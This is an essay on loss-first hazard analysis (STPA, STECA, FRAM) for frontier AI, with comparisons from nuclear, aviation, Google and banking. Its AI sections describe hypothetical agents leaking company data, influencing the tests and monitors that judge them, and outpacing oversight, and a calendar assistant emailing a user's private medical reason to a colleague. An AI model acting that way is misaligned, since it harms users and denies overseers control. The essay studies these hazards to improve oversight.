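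STPA doesn't require such a narrow choice of losses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives human extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control as examples of losses STPA can cover. But OpenAI's framework covers harm to the public better than Mylius's trial or the study by Carlucci and colleagues, because its definition of severe harm includes deaths and economic damage whether or not OpenAI itself suffers. Starting from losses doesn't ensure that the public's losses are included, which is a good reason to take up Dobbe's suggestion of giving the people most at risk a say.

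### Catastrophe without a dangerous model

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires no sudden jump in AI's abilities and no AI that seeks power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought. A government that depends on taxes from its workers has reason to keep them productive and cooperative. If it could fund itself from taxes on AI companies' profits instead, it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

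Competition would push institutions in this direction, because a company that kept people in charge of every decision could lose to one that didn't. Some obvious remedies could also backfire. If the government taxed AI and gave the money to citizens, they would depend on the government for their income, which would give it power over them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

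A developer who started from dangerous capabilities would probably miss this loss of influence, because the capability responsible is doing ordinary work well and cheaply, which is what customers pay for. The outcome could still meet most of OpenAI's criteria. It would be severe and new, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a causal path to it. Although it would happen slowly, they expect it to be effectively irreversible. The main obstacle is measurability, because how much influence people lose depends on how institutions use AI, and no test of a model would closely track that.

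An analyst who starts from losses can include disempowerment, but only by naming the right loss. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may stay wealthy while losing their say over the economy. A list of only deaths and lost money would leave this out. In the more extreme version, people struggle to afford basic necessities, so the same list would include the harm, although by then it might be too late to do much about it. To cover both versions, the list would need a loss such as "people can no longer influence the institutions that govern them".

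Both kinds of analysis could help to detect the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, none of which is a property of a model. They also want tests of how well models can influence people's emotions, write persuasively and create new ideologies. These are capability tests in an area that OpenAI removed from its list of tracked categories.

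An analyst can name a loss without knowing who could prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the product of many interacting systems, with no single defining event. The rest of society would have to do much of the work of reducing the risk, by managing how it adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. This makes it hard to draw a control structure. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their STPA framework does not yet fully address systems with no single controller.

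The danger of disempowerment is also open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies an assumption these scenarios share, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. An analyst can list disempowerment as a loss without settling whether that assumption holds, but would want a better idea of how likely disempowerment is before spending much on preventing it.

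Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers another slow route to catastrophe. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms weaken society until another event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. An illustrative scenario set in 2040 combines manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and the erosion of rights, each of which makes the others harder to deal with. For example, people who no longer trust what they read may struggle to agree on a response to an attack.

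Some invented numbers show why assessing these harms separately could fail. Suppose a society can survive a shock of up to 100 units, and each of five harms reduces that by 15. With all five, it can survive only

100 − (5 × 15) = 25.

A shock of 30 would therefore destroy it. With any four of the harms, it could have survived a shock of up to 40, so an analyst who considered the harms one at a time might dismiss each of them.

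STPA defines a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. A society too fragile to survive a modest shock fits that definition, whatever made it fragile. Starting from that state gives the analyst a reason to add up the causes. OpenAI's severity test does not, because it is applied to one area of capability at a time. But someone still has to decide how fragile is too fragile, and Kasirzadeh leaves that to other work. A capability list would also catch parts of the scenario, such as AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks on power grids.

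An analyst who finds "people die" too vague could start from the systems that keep people alive. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts catastrophes by which critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Ways of producing food without much sunlight would help after any of them, but researchers who studied each event separately could easily underrate that remedy.

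The same approach could work for AI. An analyst could take the food supply and ask how AI might disrupt it, whether through a cyberattack, a faulty forecast or many suppliers relying on the same model. The food supply is a more specific starting point than a death, and the analyst wouldn't have to guess in advance which abilities were dangerous. Avin and colleagues also suggest combining critical systems, ways a threat can spread and failures of prevention to look for neglected risks.

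Avin and colleagues accept that a complete list of global catastrophic risks may be impossible. Their classification has room for AI accidents and slower harms, but the only AI scenario among the eight in their main table is weaponised AI. Relative disempowerment would be harder to fit in, because they define a critical system by its importance to humanity's ability to survive in its current form, and people could survive comfortably for a long time without much say in how they were governed. An analyst who cared about disempowerment would have to add it to the classification.

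## What comparisons in other industries show

In at least two published comparisons, STPA and older methods did about equally well, so Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA has found more hazards in every comparison is too strong. Where STPA did better, the reason was often something other than starting from losses.

The AI studies described so far tried only STPA. In other industries, engineers have applied STPA and older methods to the same nuclear plant, helicopter or car, which at least lets them compare the results.

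### Several methods, one system

The most persuasive result in STPA's favour comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body funded by power companies. In 2013 it compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA and other methods on a nuclear plant's digital controls. The plant had had an incident that the analysts did not know about. According to Leveson, only the analysts using STPA found the scenario that led to it.

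This is a better test than counting hazards, because the danger was certainly real and nobody could work backwards from the answer. But it rests on one incident. Suppose five methods each had a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that exactly one of them would succeed is

5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41,

or 41%, so a lone winner would not be surprising even if all five were equally good. The chance that the lone winner would be STPA in particular is about 8%, which makes the result suggestive but no more than that.

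EPRI, the organisation behind STPA's best result, did not want nuclear engineers to give up fault trees. It concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital systems in nuclear plants, and suggested combining two existing ones. Sandia National Laboratories then developed HAZCADS, a procedure that joins STPA to fault trees.

In *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016) used STPA on the crew warning system of a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and compared their results with a traditional analysis done independently by others. They identified every hazard cause listed in the traditional analysis, as well as design flaws, crew behaviour and component interactions that it did not include.

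The independent analysis is a strength of this study, but the STPA team was hardly neutral. Five of the six authors were at MIT, and one of them was Leveson. A team that wants to demonstrate a new method may search harder than engineers completing a routine analysis. The study also covered only the warnings for the electrical system and flight controls, out of more than 200 warnings on the aircraft.

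Much of the other favourable evidence also comes from people with a stake in the method. Leveson and Thomas co-wrote a 2014 study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA found everything in the existing fault tree and more. Thomas also wrote a 2024 evaluation of STPA's use in aviation for the US transport department. The people who know a method best are often the ones who can apply it properly, but results from people with less at stake deserve more weight.

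In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) analysed the backup cooling for the spent fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. If the main cooling fails and the water boils away, operators can pump in more. The plant already had a fault tree for this system, which included failures from an FMEA and operator mistakes from a separate study.

The FMEA listed 40 ways in which 27 components could fail, and Koivisto found all 40 with STPA. The STPA results also included more detailed scenarios much like the four operator errors in the fault tree. For example, the plant's model had a single probability for operators failing to recognise that they needed the backup system or failing to operate it. With STPA, Koivisto could describe how an operator might follow the wrong procedure and connect the pump to an empty tank.

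Koivisto still concluded that STPA seemed to offer "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". The system is fairly simple and has no automatic control, so STPA was less likely to find anything new. Koivisto thought FMEA was probably better for failures of single components. But nuclear industry experts liked the control diagram, because it combined information from many documents into one picture that people from different disciplines could discuss.

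*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) is the other study that got similar results from both methods. It applied them to a system that warns drivers of a collision ahead and can brake for them. Unlike the Loviisa pool, this system depends heavily on software, where STPA is supposed to be strongest.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. There was no significant difference in how easy they found the methods to understand or use. The experiment is a fairer test than most, but results from 21 students don't show much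 about what experienced engineers would find, and it measured software safety requirements, which STPA is particularly good at producing.

Counting results is a poor way to compare methods. Koivisto noticed that the number of loss scenarios depended heavily on how willing the analyst was to merge similar ones. If any of five valves could stick for any of three reasons, one analyst might write a single scenario and another might write 15, even though both knew the same things. A count also gives the same weight to a scenario that would melt the fuel and one that would only delay a repair. EPRI's hidden incident avoids both problems, so it is stronger evidence here than a long list of extra scenarios.

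### Losses or control?

The three main methods differ in where they start and in what they look for.

| | Looks for failures | Looks for inadequate control |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the loss, or close to it | Fault tree | STPA |
| Starts from the parts | FMEA | No established method |

In EPRI's comparison, the analysts who used fault trees started near the loss but still did not find the incident.

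The helicopter study supports the same conclusion. Abrecht and colleagues write that STPA begins like any other hazard analysis, by identifying the accidents and hazards to consider. They defined accidents as loss of or major damage to the aircraft, and death or serious injury, which was close to the definitions in the traditional analysis. The two analyses differed in their hazards. For instance, the STPA team used "lack of aircraft control", which can occur without a failure, so they also looked for other causes.

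STPA analyses may also have gained from drawing a wider system boundary. Abrecht and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of STPA with a standard aviation procedure, both applied to an aircraft's wheel brakes. The standard procedure placed the crew outside the system and left software out of its calculations. An analyst who excludes the crew will not find a pilot's mistake, whether the analysis starts from the crash or from the brakes.

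Thomas gives two examples of fault trees that left out something important. One, for preventing collisions between aircraft, included the possibility that no alert appeared, but not that the air traffic controller failed to notice an alert. The other included controllers checking the speed difference between two aircraft incorrectly, but not failing to check it at all.

A fault tree could easily have included both omissions. But Thomas complains that the method gives analysts little help in thinking of them, because it has no standard model of the system and no systematic way to search for causes, so analysts have to rely on their own mental models. STPA has analysts ask about missing commands, which would have brought up the missing check, though an analyst building a fault tree could ask the same question.

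Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, argue that fault trees and FMECA both miss design errors, although only fault trees start near the loss. They demonstrate STPA on a hypothetical rocket, so their claim about the methods is an argument, not a trial result.

STPA and FMEA differ in both their starting point and their accident model, so finding that they perform similarly is more informative than finding that one performs better, which could be due to either difference. On the collision-warning system, changing both made little difference. This suggests that neither mattered much there, unless an advantage in one cancelled a disadvantage in the other.

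Comparing fault trees with FMEA would better isolate the effect of the starting point. The students in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment used both, but there were too few of them to detect anything but a large difference. Another useful study would fill the empty cell in the table by having analysts start from each component's commands, with no list of losses, and look for inadequate control. For now, these studies give reasonable support to modelling control and very little to starting from losses.

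Starting from losses might still save time, but nobody in these studies showed that it does. Abrecht and colleagues claim this as the great advantage of working from the top down, because the analyst can ignore features that don't affect the safety of the whole aircraft, but they did not measure the time saved. Koivisto and the students both needed more time for STPA. Some of that time went into modelling control, so their results don't refute the claim.

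### Google's outages

Google's engineers have tried STPA on large software systems, where the main loss is usually an outage. Mylius cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of the company's pilot, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had contributed to serious problems. Falzone and Thomas judged that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

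If part-time meant half-time, that is five months of one engineer's work, which is cheap for four major incidents at Google. But the judgement came afterwards. An analyst who finds a defect before an outage doesn't know that it will be the one that matters, and has to persuade somebody to fix it. Suppose an early analysis would have found each of the four defects with a chance of 80%, the engineers would have given it priority half the time, and they would have finished the repair in time in three cases out of four. The expected number of incidents prevented would then be

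4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.2,

which would still have been worth the effort, but is much less than four. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, a post about reliability engineering, objects to this kind of reckoning in general. It recommends thinking of reliability work as improving a system's odds, instead of counting the past incidents it would have prevented.

The pilot also had no comparison group. Two good engineers with five months to look for problems would probably have found some using any method or no method.

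A later Google article for USENIX, the computing association, describes an outage in 2021. Google uses a program that automatically reduces the computing resources reserved for a service if it consistently uses less than its share. The program received usage figures for one critical service that were much too low, and scheduled a cut that would leave the service short. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody had set it up to alert anyone. The cut went ahead and caused a significant outage.

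STPA suits this case well. The program did what its designers intended, and the system spent weeks in a hazardous state before any loss, so there was plenty of time to act. The engineers had thought carefully about how the program calculated a cut, but much less about the information it relied on. The article does not make clear whether Google's analysts identified the scenario before or after the outage, but it claims that they have since anticipated similar problems in many other systems.

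A case from Google Maps is better evidence, because the analysis came first. Google Maps engineer Theo Klein describes it in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. His colleagues had designed a program to mark closed roads on the map, and everyone who reviewed the design had approved it. Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA, and they found about three gaps.

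The program would compare each new list of closed roads with the previous one and send any differences to the map. Suppose 25th Street first appears on Tuesday's list, but the request to close it on the map fails. On Wednesday the street is on both lists, so the program finds no difference and never resends the request. Drivers could then follow Google's directions into a parade. Comparing the new list with the map itself would avoid this.

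*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) presents this as a design flaw in which no component failed. That description slightly overstates the case for STPA, because in Klein's own account the trouble starts with a failed request. An FMEA analyst would have listed that failure and might have found the flaw by tracing its effects as far as Wednesday. STPA did clearly outperform an ordinary design review.

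Klein and colleagues say that the incident "never happened" because they found and fixed the flaw. They are probably right about the flaw, but nobody can observe whether the incident would have happened without the fix. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, likewise claims to have prevented major incidents and saved months of rework. More convincing evidence would come from comparing later outages in systems that Google had analysed with those in similar systems that it had not, preferably with the analysed systems chosen at random. Google has enough systems to try this, unlike most nuclear operators.

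### What the analysis costs

Klein and colleagues put the road-closure analysis at 26 engineer-hours, compared with months to repair the design after launch. Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, used STPA on a programme for choosing training materials about generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months. The paper's total of about 50 hours is right if it counts the time of all three people. The USENIX article reports that each analysis of Google's more complex systems takes weeks of engineers' time and produces hundreds of scenarios.

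These figures leave out most of the work of fixing the flaws an analysis finds. In an early use of STPA on the US missile defence system, two people spent three months on the analysis and found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. The delay may have been well worthwhile, but a company deciding whether to use STPA should budget for repairs as well as analysis.

The figures also depend on somebody involved already knowing the method. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes how hard it is to train people. Google's software engineers found examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interesting but did not see how they applied to software. Registration for a three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Most who came enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. Google has continued the training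 with shorter tutorials and recorded lessons.

*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, advises beginners to choose a simple case, because even a narrow system can lead to a long analysis. It describes the official handbook as rather vague about how to identify loss scenarios. The guide recommends using STPA to supplement older methods, which would add to the work those methods already require.

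Engineers then need a way to choose which scenarios to address. Koivisto points out that standard STPA doesn't provide one, which is a problem for an existing plant, where nobody can afford to fix everything. Berger uses the Risk Priority Number, a scoring system from FMEA. Google's engineers consider how many ways a scenario could occur and, above all, how cheaply they could prevent it. They accept that this departs from the approach taught at MIT, which they consider suited to nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to address every scenario.

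Ranking scenarios by the cost of preventing them makes sense for road closures, but it would be a bad rule for a catastrophe that is expensive to prevent, because that scenario could stay at the bottom of the list indefinitely.

### Banks and power companies

Banks and power companies also have methods that start from the outcome, but these don't use STPA's model of control. An ordinary stress test estimates a bank's losses from a shock such as a recession. In a **reverse stress test**, the bank assumes that it has failed and works backward to what could have caused the failure. British regulators began requiring reverse stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

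Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans and £8 billion of capital to absorb losses, and loses 40% of the value of any loan that defaults. Its capital runs out when the share of loans in default reaches

8 / (100 × 0.4) = 0.2,

or 20%. The bank's staff then consider what could make a fifth of its borrowers default, such as a collapse in property prices where most of them live. An ordinary stress test might never reach 20%, because the people who choose the recession tend to choose one that the bank survives.

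The result of a reverse stress test depends on how the bank's staff define failure. A bank can fail because borrowers default or because too many depositors want their money at once. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. A test that started from "we cannot pay our depositors" would lead staff to that scenario, but one that started from "borrowers' defaults use up our capital" would not.

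There is little evidence on whether reverse stress tests prevent failures. Large banks rarely fail, and regulators raised capital requirements in the same period, so even a clear fall in failures would be hard to attribute to the tests. There is still some reason to expect a benefit, because the tests may well make directors think about events they would prefer to ignore.

Idaho National Laboratory starts from unacceptable losses in a method called **consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering**. A power company first picks the few events it could not tolerate, such as the destruction of equipment that would take a year to replace. Its engineers map the systems involved, then work out how a skilled attacker could use them to cause the event. Finally, they change the equipment or the way people operate it so that the attack cannot succeed. They assume that the attacker will get into the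 network, and they consider the attacker's abilities at the third step, after the company has decided what it must protect.

The laboratory tried this with Florida Power & Light, one of the largest American utilities, and has promoted it since. Much as with STPA, the published support consists mainly of accounts by people who developed the method or took part. Successful attacks on this scale are too rare to show whether companies that use the method suffer fewer of them. But engineers can test some of the protections directly. For example, they can command a turbine to spin too fast and see whether the mechanical device meant to prevent this works, without needing to know who might one day send that command.

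## What loss-first studies of frontier AI have found

Two of the most detailed trials of STPA on frontier AI each examined an AI agent working inside the company that built it. Mylius analysed a research agent that runs experiments using secret code, and assumed that nobody yet knows whether the company can trust it. Carlucci and colleagues analysed an agent that writes code and can change the company's software. Mylius took the set-up from a published sketch of a safety case, and Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical developer from public documents, so neither trial used a real company's internal records.

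### A shutdown that comes too late

Mylius drew the system boundary around the whole company. The system includes the researcher who uses the agent, the programs that monitor its work, a human auditor who inspects anything suspicious, and a safety team that can shut the agent down. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then analyzed how one loss, of intellectual property, could result from one hazard, an agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Mylius explored four of the unsafe control actions this analysis produced, chosen to show a range of causes rather than for their importance.

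In one loss scenario, the safety team notices that the agent has tried to leak data but delays shutting it down because the company wants an urgent research project finished first. Mylius gives four causes. The company's commercial goals conflict with its security rules, and the security staff don't have the authority to overrule the research leaders. The team also wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough while the agent finishes, and the decision-makers underestimate how much harm a leak would do. The agent then succeeds in leaking the data, and the delay sets a precedent that other teams can use to request exceptions.

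Some invented figures show how underestimating the cost could lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a shutdown would cost $2 million in delayed research, and letting the agent continue carries a 5% chance of a leak that costs $100 million. The expected cost of continuing, in millions of dollars, is

0.05 × 100 = 5,

so the team should shut the agent down. If the team believes that the chance is 1% and that a leak would cost $50 million, the expected cost appears to be only $0.5 million, and continuing looks sensible.

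A capability test can't reveal this problem because it measures what the agent can do, not whether a research director can overrule the security team. A more accurate monitor wouldn't help either, because the monitor in this scenario worked correctly. Testing still helps in judging how much the delay matters, since waiting does little harm if the agent can't complete the leak.

Carlucci and colleagues found a similar danger, in which the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may see the problem but spend too long getting approval, or the warning may reach the team late. Public documents suggest a person reviews flagged work about 30 minutes after the agent finishes it. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take another 180 actions in that time.

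Barrett and colleagues analysed a very simple control structure, in which people direct a system that contains an AI, rather than a particular company. They listed ways those people could lose control while the system is operating. One is that they know they should switch the AI off but have come to depend on it. A company may need the revenue, an essential service may have no other way to operate, or executives may have staked their reputations on the project.

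All three studies therefore warn that people may shut an AI down too late or not at all. But the studies are less independent than they look. Mylius commented on the paper by Carlucci and colleagues and shared his experience of STPA with Barrett and colleagues, and Sean Fillingham co-wrote both groups' papers.

### Duties with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues' most concrete findings come from a second method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which engineers use to check a design that exists only on paper. They combined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports and laws into one description of how a developer should work. They drew 21 control relationships from it, recording who acts, what they direct and what feedback they get, and found about 50 gaps.

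The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, so most of the gaps there concern quantities, such as whether a few reviewers can keep up with the code an agent produces. The documents are much vaguer about who is in charge. Four duties have no named owner:

- Maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources a model may use.
- Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use of models and summarising it every quarter, a duty under California's SB 53.
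- Pausing or restricting a model, or giving its work to a weaker but more trusted one, if confidence in it drops.
- Reporting safety incidents to the regulator, also a duty under SB 53.

The documents also describe mechanisms that limit what an agent can do, but not who writes the rules those mechanisms enforce. A code reviewer looks at one change at a time, so if nobody is responsible for the rules as a whole, a long series of small exceptions could give an agent far more freedom than anyone would have agreed to at the start.

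Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive safety officer can widen a model's deployment by authorising temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but they found nobody with a matching power to narrow it. Their table partly contradicts this, because it lists the same officer as able to "authorise or restrict" deployment as part of general decisions about scaling. The gap seems to be that the documents name nobody who can pull back a model already in use.

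Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned a duty internally without disclosing it. For example, when OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, somebody there evidently had the power to narrow a model's use. Carlucci and colleagues also worked from Anthropic's February policy, which the company has since revised, so some gaps may have closed. Their findings are mainly about disclosure. An outsider can't tell a company that has rehearsed a pause from one that has never decided who would order it. Companies could fix much of this with little effort by publishing which role has each duty.

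These findings support modelling control more than they support starting from losses. STECA, as Carlucci and colleagues use it, starts from a description of who controls what, and an analyst could, without listing any losses, find that nobody is responsible for a duty.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that analysing the model alone would not have revealed any of this. They are right, but that is a weak baseline, because testing only a model doesn't show how the company around it makes decisions. A competent management auditor with the same documents might also have asked who can pause a model. Carlucci and colleagues ruled out fault trees and FMEA because of those methods' assumptions, without trying them on the same system.

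### How safeguards weaken in ordinary use

For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues did start from losses. Their six are the loss of intellectual property, ethical standards or safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They identified eight hazards that could lead to them:

- The agent has more access than its task requires.
- The company adopts the agent's work without an effective independent check.
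- Automated programs filter all the monitoring data before a person sees any.
- The safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy.
- Somebody gives the agent a task beyond what the company has validated it for.
- The agent works faster than its overseers can notice and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it.
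- The company depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

Capability tests are essential for preventing a mismatch between the agent's safeguards and its abilities, because they measure those abilities. They help less with the other hazards, which depend largely on how the company uses the agent.

STPA identifies these states but is less suited to explaining how a company could gradually end up in one while everybody does their job reasonably well. To explain that, Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). The analyst lists the activities that make up the work, considers how each normally varies, and asks what would happen if several varied in an unhelpful direction at once.

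The main example is drift. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to the access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the AI agent produces more code. Each decision is reasonable. But if reviewers have 50 hours a week and the number of changes rises from 200 to 1,000, the review time per change falls from 15 minutes to three.

Drift is especially dangerous when it affects every safeguard at once. Suppose the programmer's own check, the code review and the monitoring each miss 10% of problems, independently of one another. Together they miss

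0.1³ = 0.001,

or one problem in 1,000. If the pressure to work faster raises each figure to 30%, they miss

0.3³ = 0.027,

or 27 in 1,000. If the three checks also come to miss the same problems, the number could approach 300 in 1,000, although the company still has three safeguards.

Carlucci and colleagues describe three more patterns. A company may replace a model overnight while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one, much as the invented city kept its old cut-off after the vendor's update. Code and tests the agent wrote earlier may gradually become the standard for judging its later work. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is right. Giving the reviewer more time would not necessarily solve this, because the explanation can influence even a careful reviewer.

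The researchers discarded two other patterns. One was data leaking as a side effect of the agent's normal work, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other was decay in the infrastructure that the safeguards run on, which turned out to be an ordinary software quality problem. Reporting these patterns was useful because it shows that the method also produces weak ideas that somebody has to filter out, though the filtering depended on the same researchers' judgement.

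The biggest limitation of this FRAM analysis is that Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how people should work, while analysts normally use FRAM to study how people actually work. So they have shown that drift could happen at an AI company, but not that it has. They suggest that companies track the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Companies would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since some of it could help an attacker.

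Barrett and colleagues describe a similar weakening of rules, in which a government or company drops a safety rule after a period without accidents. Suppose that, even with no rule, an accident has only a 10% chance of happening in any year. The chance of two quiet years is then

0.9² = 0.81,

or 81%, so two quiet years are very weak evidence that a rule was unnecessary.

### Harm from ordinary abilities

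An agent can cause a loss without access to a company's secrets. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. Its user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. Nobody attacks the assistant, and it resolves the clash by moving the meeting, but it also emails a colleague and reveals the reason.

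A list of dangerous capabilities probably wouldn't include sending email. Doshi et al. ask what each person affected by an AI assistant values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The user's colleagues value prompt notice, so another is learning of a meeting change too late. A designer who considered only privacy could stop the assistant from sending email at all, and the colleagues would then turn up to a meeting that had moved.

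Doshi and colleagues used these losses to derive rules precise enough for a computer to check. Each change to an event must lead directly to one email to every attendee, and no email may contain details that must be kept from its recipient. Software outside the agent would enforce the rules by blocking some actions and asking the user to confirm others. The researchers built a formal model of this arrangement and ran an automated checker on it, which quickly found ways for private information to leak when the rules were left out and found none when they were included.

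That result is stronger than a written list of hazards, but its scope is narrow. The checker examined sequences of actions only up to a fixed length, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the appointment is wrongly marked as public in the calendar, the assistant can obey every rule and still reveal it. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one narrow job because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything.

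Barrett and colleagues consider losses caused partly by an AI being less capable than people believe, which someone looking for dangerous capabilities could easily miss. In their worked example, a fictional intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. An agent that is bad at recognising plots could contribute to that loss, especially if staff keep relying on it after it makes mistakes. Staff could also make the agent worse by adding a search term that unexpectedly changes how it treats other messages.

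Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply to the agency, but they had designed both the framework and the example, and they did not compare the framework with another method. The example also shows how much the analysis depends on the list of losses. This list has only one entry, so it omits the harm to an innocent person whom the agent flags.

### Two analysts, two lists

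Mylius's trial and the STPA by Carlucci and colleagues both concern an AI agent inside an AI company and take the company's point of view, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the results depend on the analyst.

| | Mylius | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of losses | 6 | 6 |
| Losses on both lists | Intellectual property, reputation, money, legal compliance | The same four |
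| Losses on one list only | Research productivity, capacity to operate | Ethical standards or safety policies, human control over infrastructure or code |
| Hazards | 18 | 8 |
| Control actions | At least 24 | 7 |

Of the eight different losses in the two lists, only four appear in both. Mylius's list doesn't include the loss of human control, which Carlucci and colleagues consider the most distinctive loss for this kind of system. The hazards also differ in number and kind. Mylius's four examples are all things the agent does, while most of the hazards Carlucci and colleagues found are weaknesses in how the company oversees it.

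Some of the difference reflects the studies' purposes, since Mylius examined one threat and Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept their control structure simple. But Carlucci and colleagues had read Mylius's paper, so fully independent analysts might have differed even more.

Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts, chosen for their different backgrounds, and comparing their lists. The comparison can also give a rough idea of how much everybody has missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards, which suggests that the second finds about half of all the hazards there are. The total would then be about

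15 / 0.5 = 30,

of which the two have found 25. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both analysts tend to overlook the same things, as people with the same training might.

In Rismani and colleagues' own case studies, the lead author alone carried out all three analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. The team had better access to people who knew the systems than the researchers who studied AI companies did. For the insulin algorithm, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The analysis of the image generators drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The analysis of the sepsis warning relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper.

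This access revealed ordinary organisational problems. The people who build a model often use data that another group collected at a different time, and they have no way to tell that group about problems. An employee responsible for checking a dataset may not have time to do so before the product launches. Of the 14 losses across the three systems, only two concern death or injury. The rest include lost time, damaged reputations and a diabetic patient's loss of comfort and autonomy.

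Rismani and colleagues also compared STPA with FMEA on image generators while developing their guidelines, according to an appendix to the study. They considered STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that arise from how a company organises its work. This is relevant evidence, but it rests on their own judgement and the comparison was not blind.

### When a language model does the analysis

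A company could get many more analyses by having language models do them. Mylius thinks STPA suits this because it divides the work into small, well-defined steps. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate their roughly 250 loss scenarios and a separate instance of the same model to sort them into 35 general types. They checked the results but warn that using a model can skew which scenarios people consider.

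In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) automated the whole procedure. Their program prompts a language model for the losses, hazards and control structure. For each command, it then creates a box for each of STPA's four questions, and the model must fill every box or explain why the question doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping questions about the commands it lists, but the model can still leave commands off the list.

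Five models analyzed an automatic braking system, a drug infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The average number of unsafe control actions they listed per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. If each command allows up to four entries, a list of 183 requires at least 46 commands and a list of 45 at least 12, so the models probably drew very different control structures. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar totals. Neither the size of the totals nor their consistency shows that the longer lists contained more real dangers. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones could perform quite differently.

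Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to the program itself, because engineers who rely on such a program need it to be safe too. The hazards they found include an unlogged request to the model, a report released with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They derived eight rules for running this kind of program, such as recording which model version produced each result.

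They then tested whether language models would find the same eight rules by analysing the program. Two stronger models together found all eight, and two weaker ones found three. The models' instructions already contained the rules, so the stronger pair's success is less impressive. The weaker pair found an average of 4.7 when given no rules, which is stronger evidence. Models that had the rules in their instructions almost never mentioned them when analysing the braking system, so they were not simply repeating what they had read.

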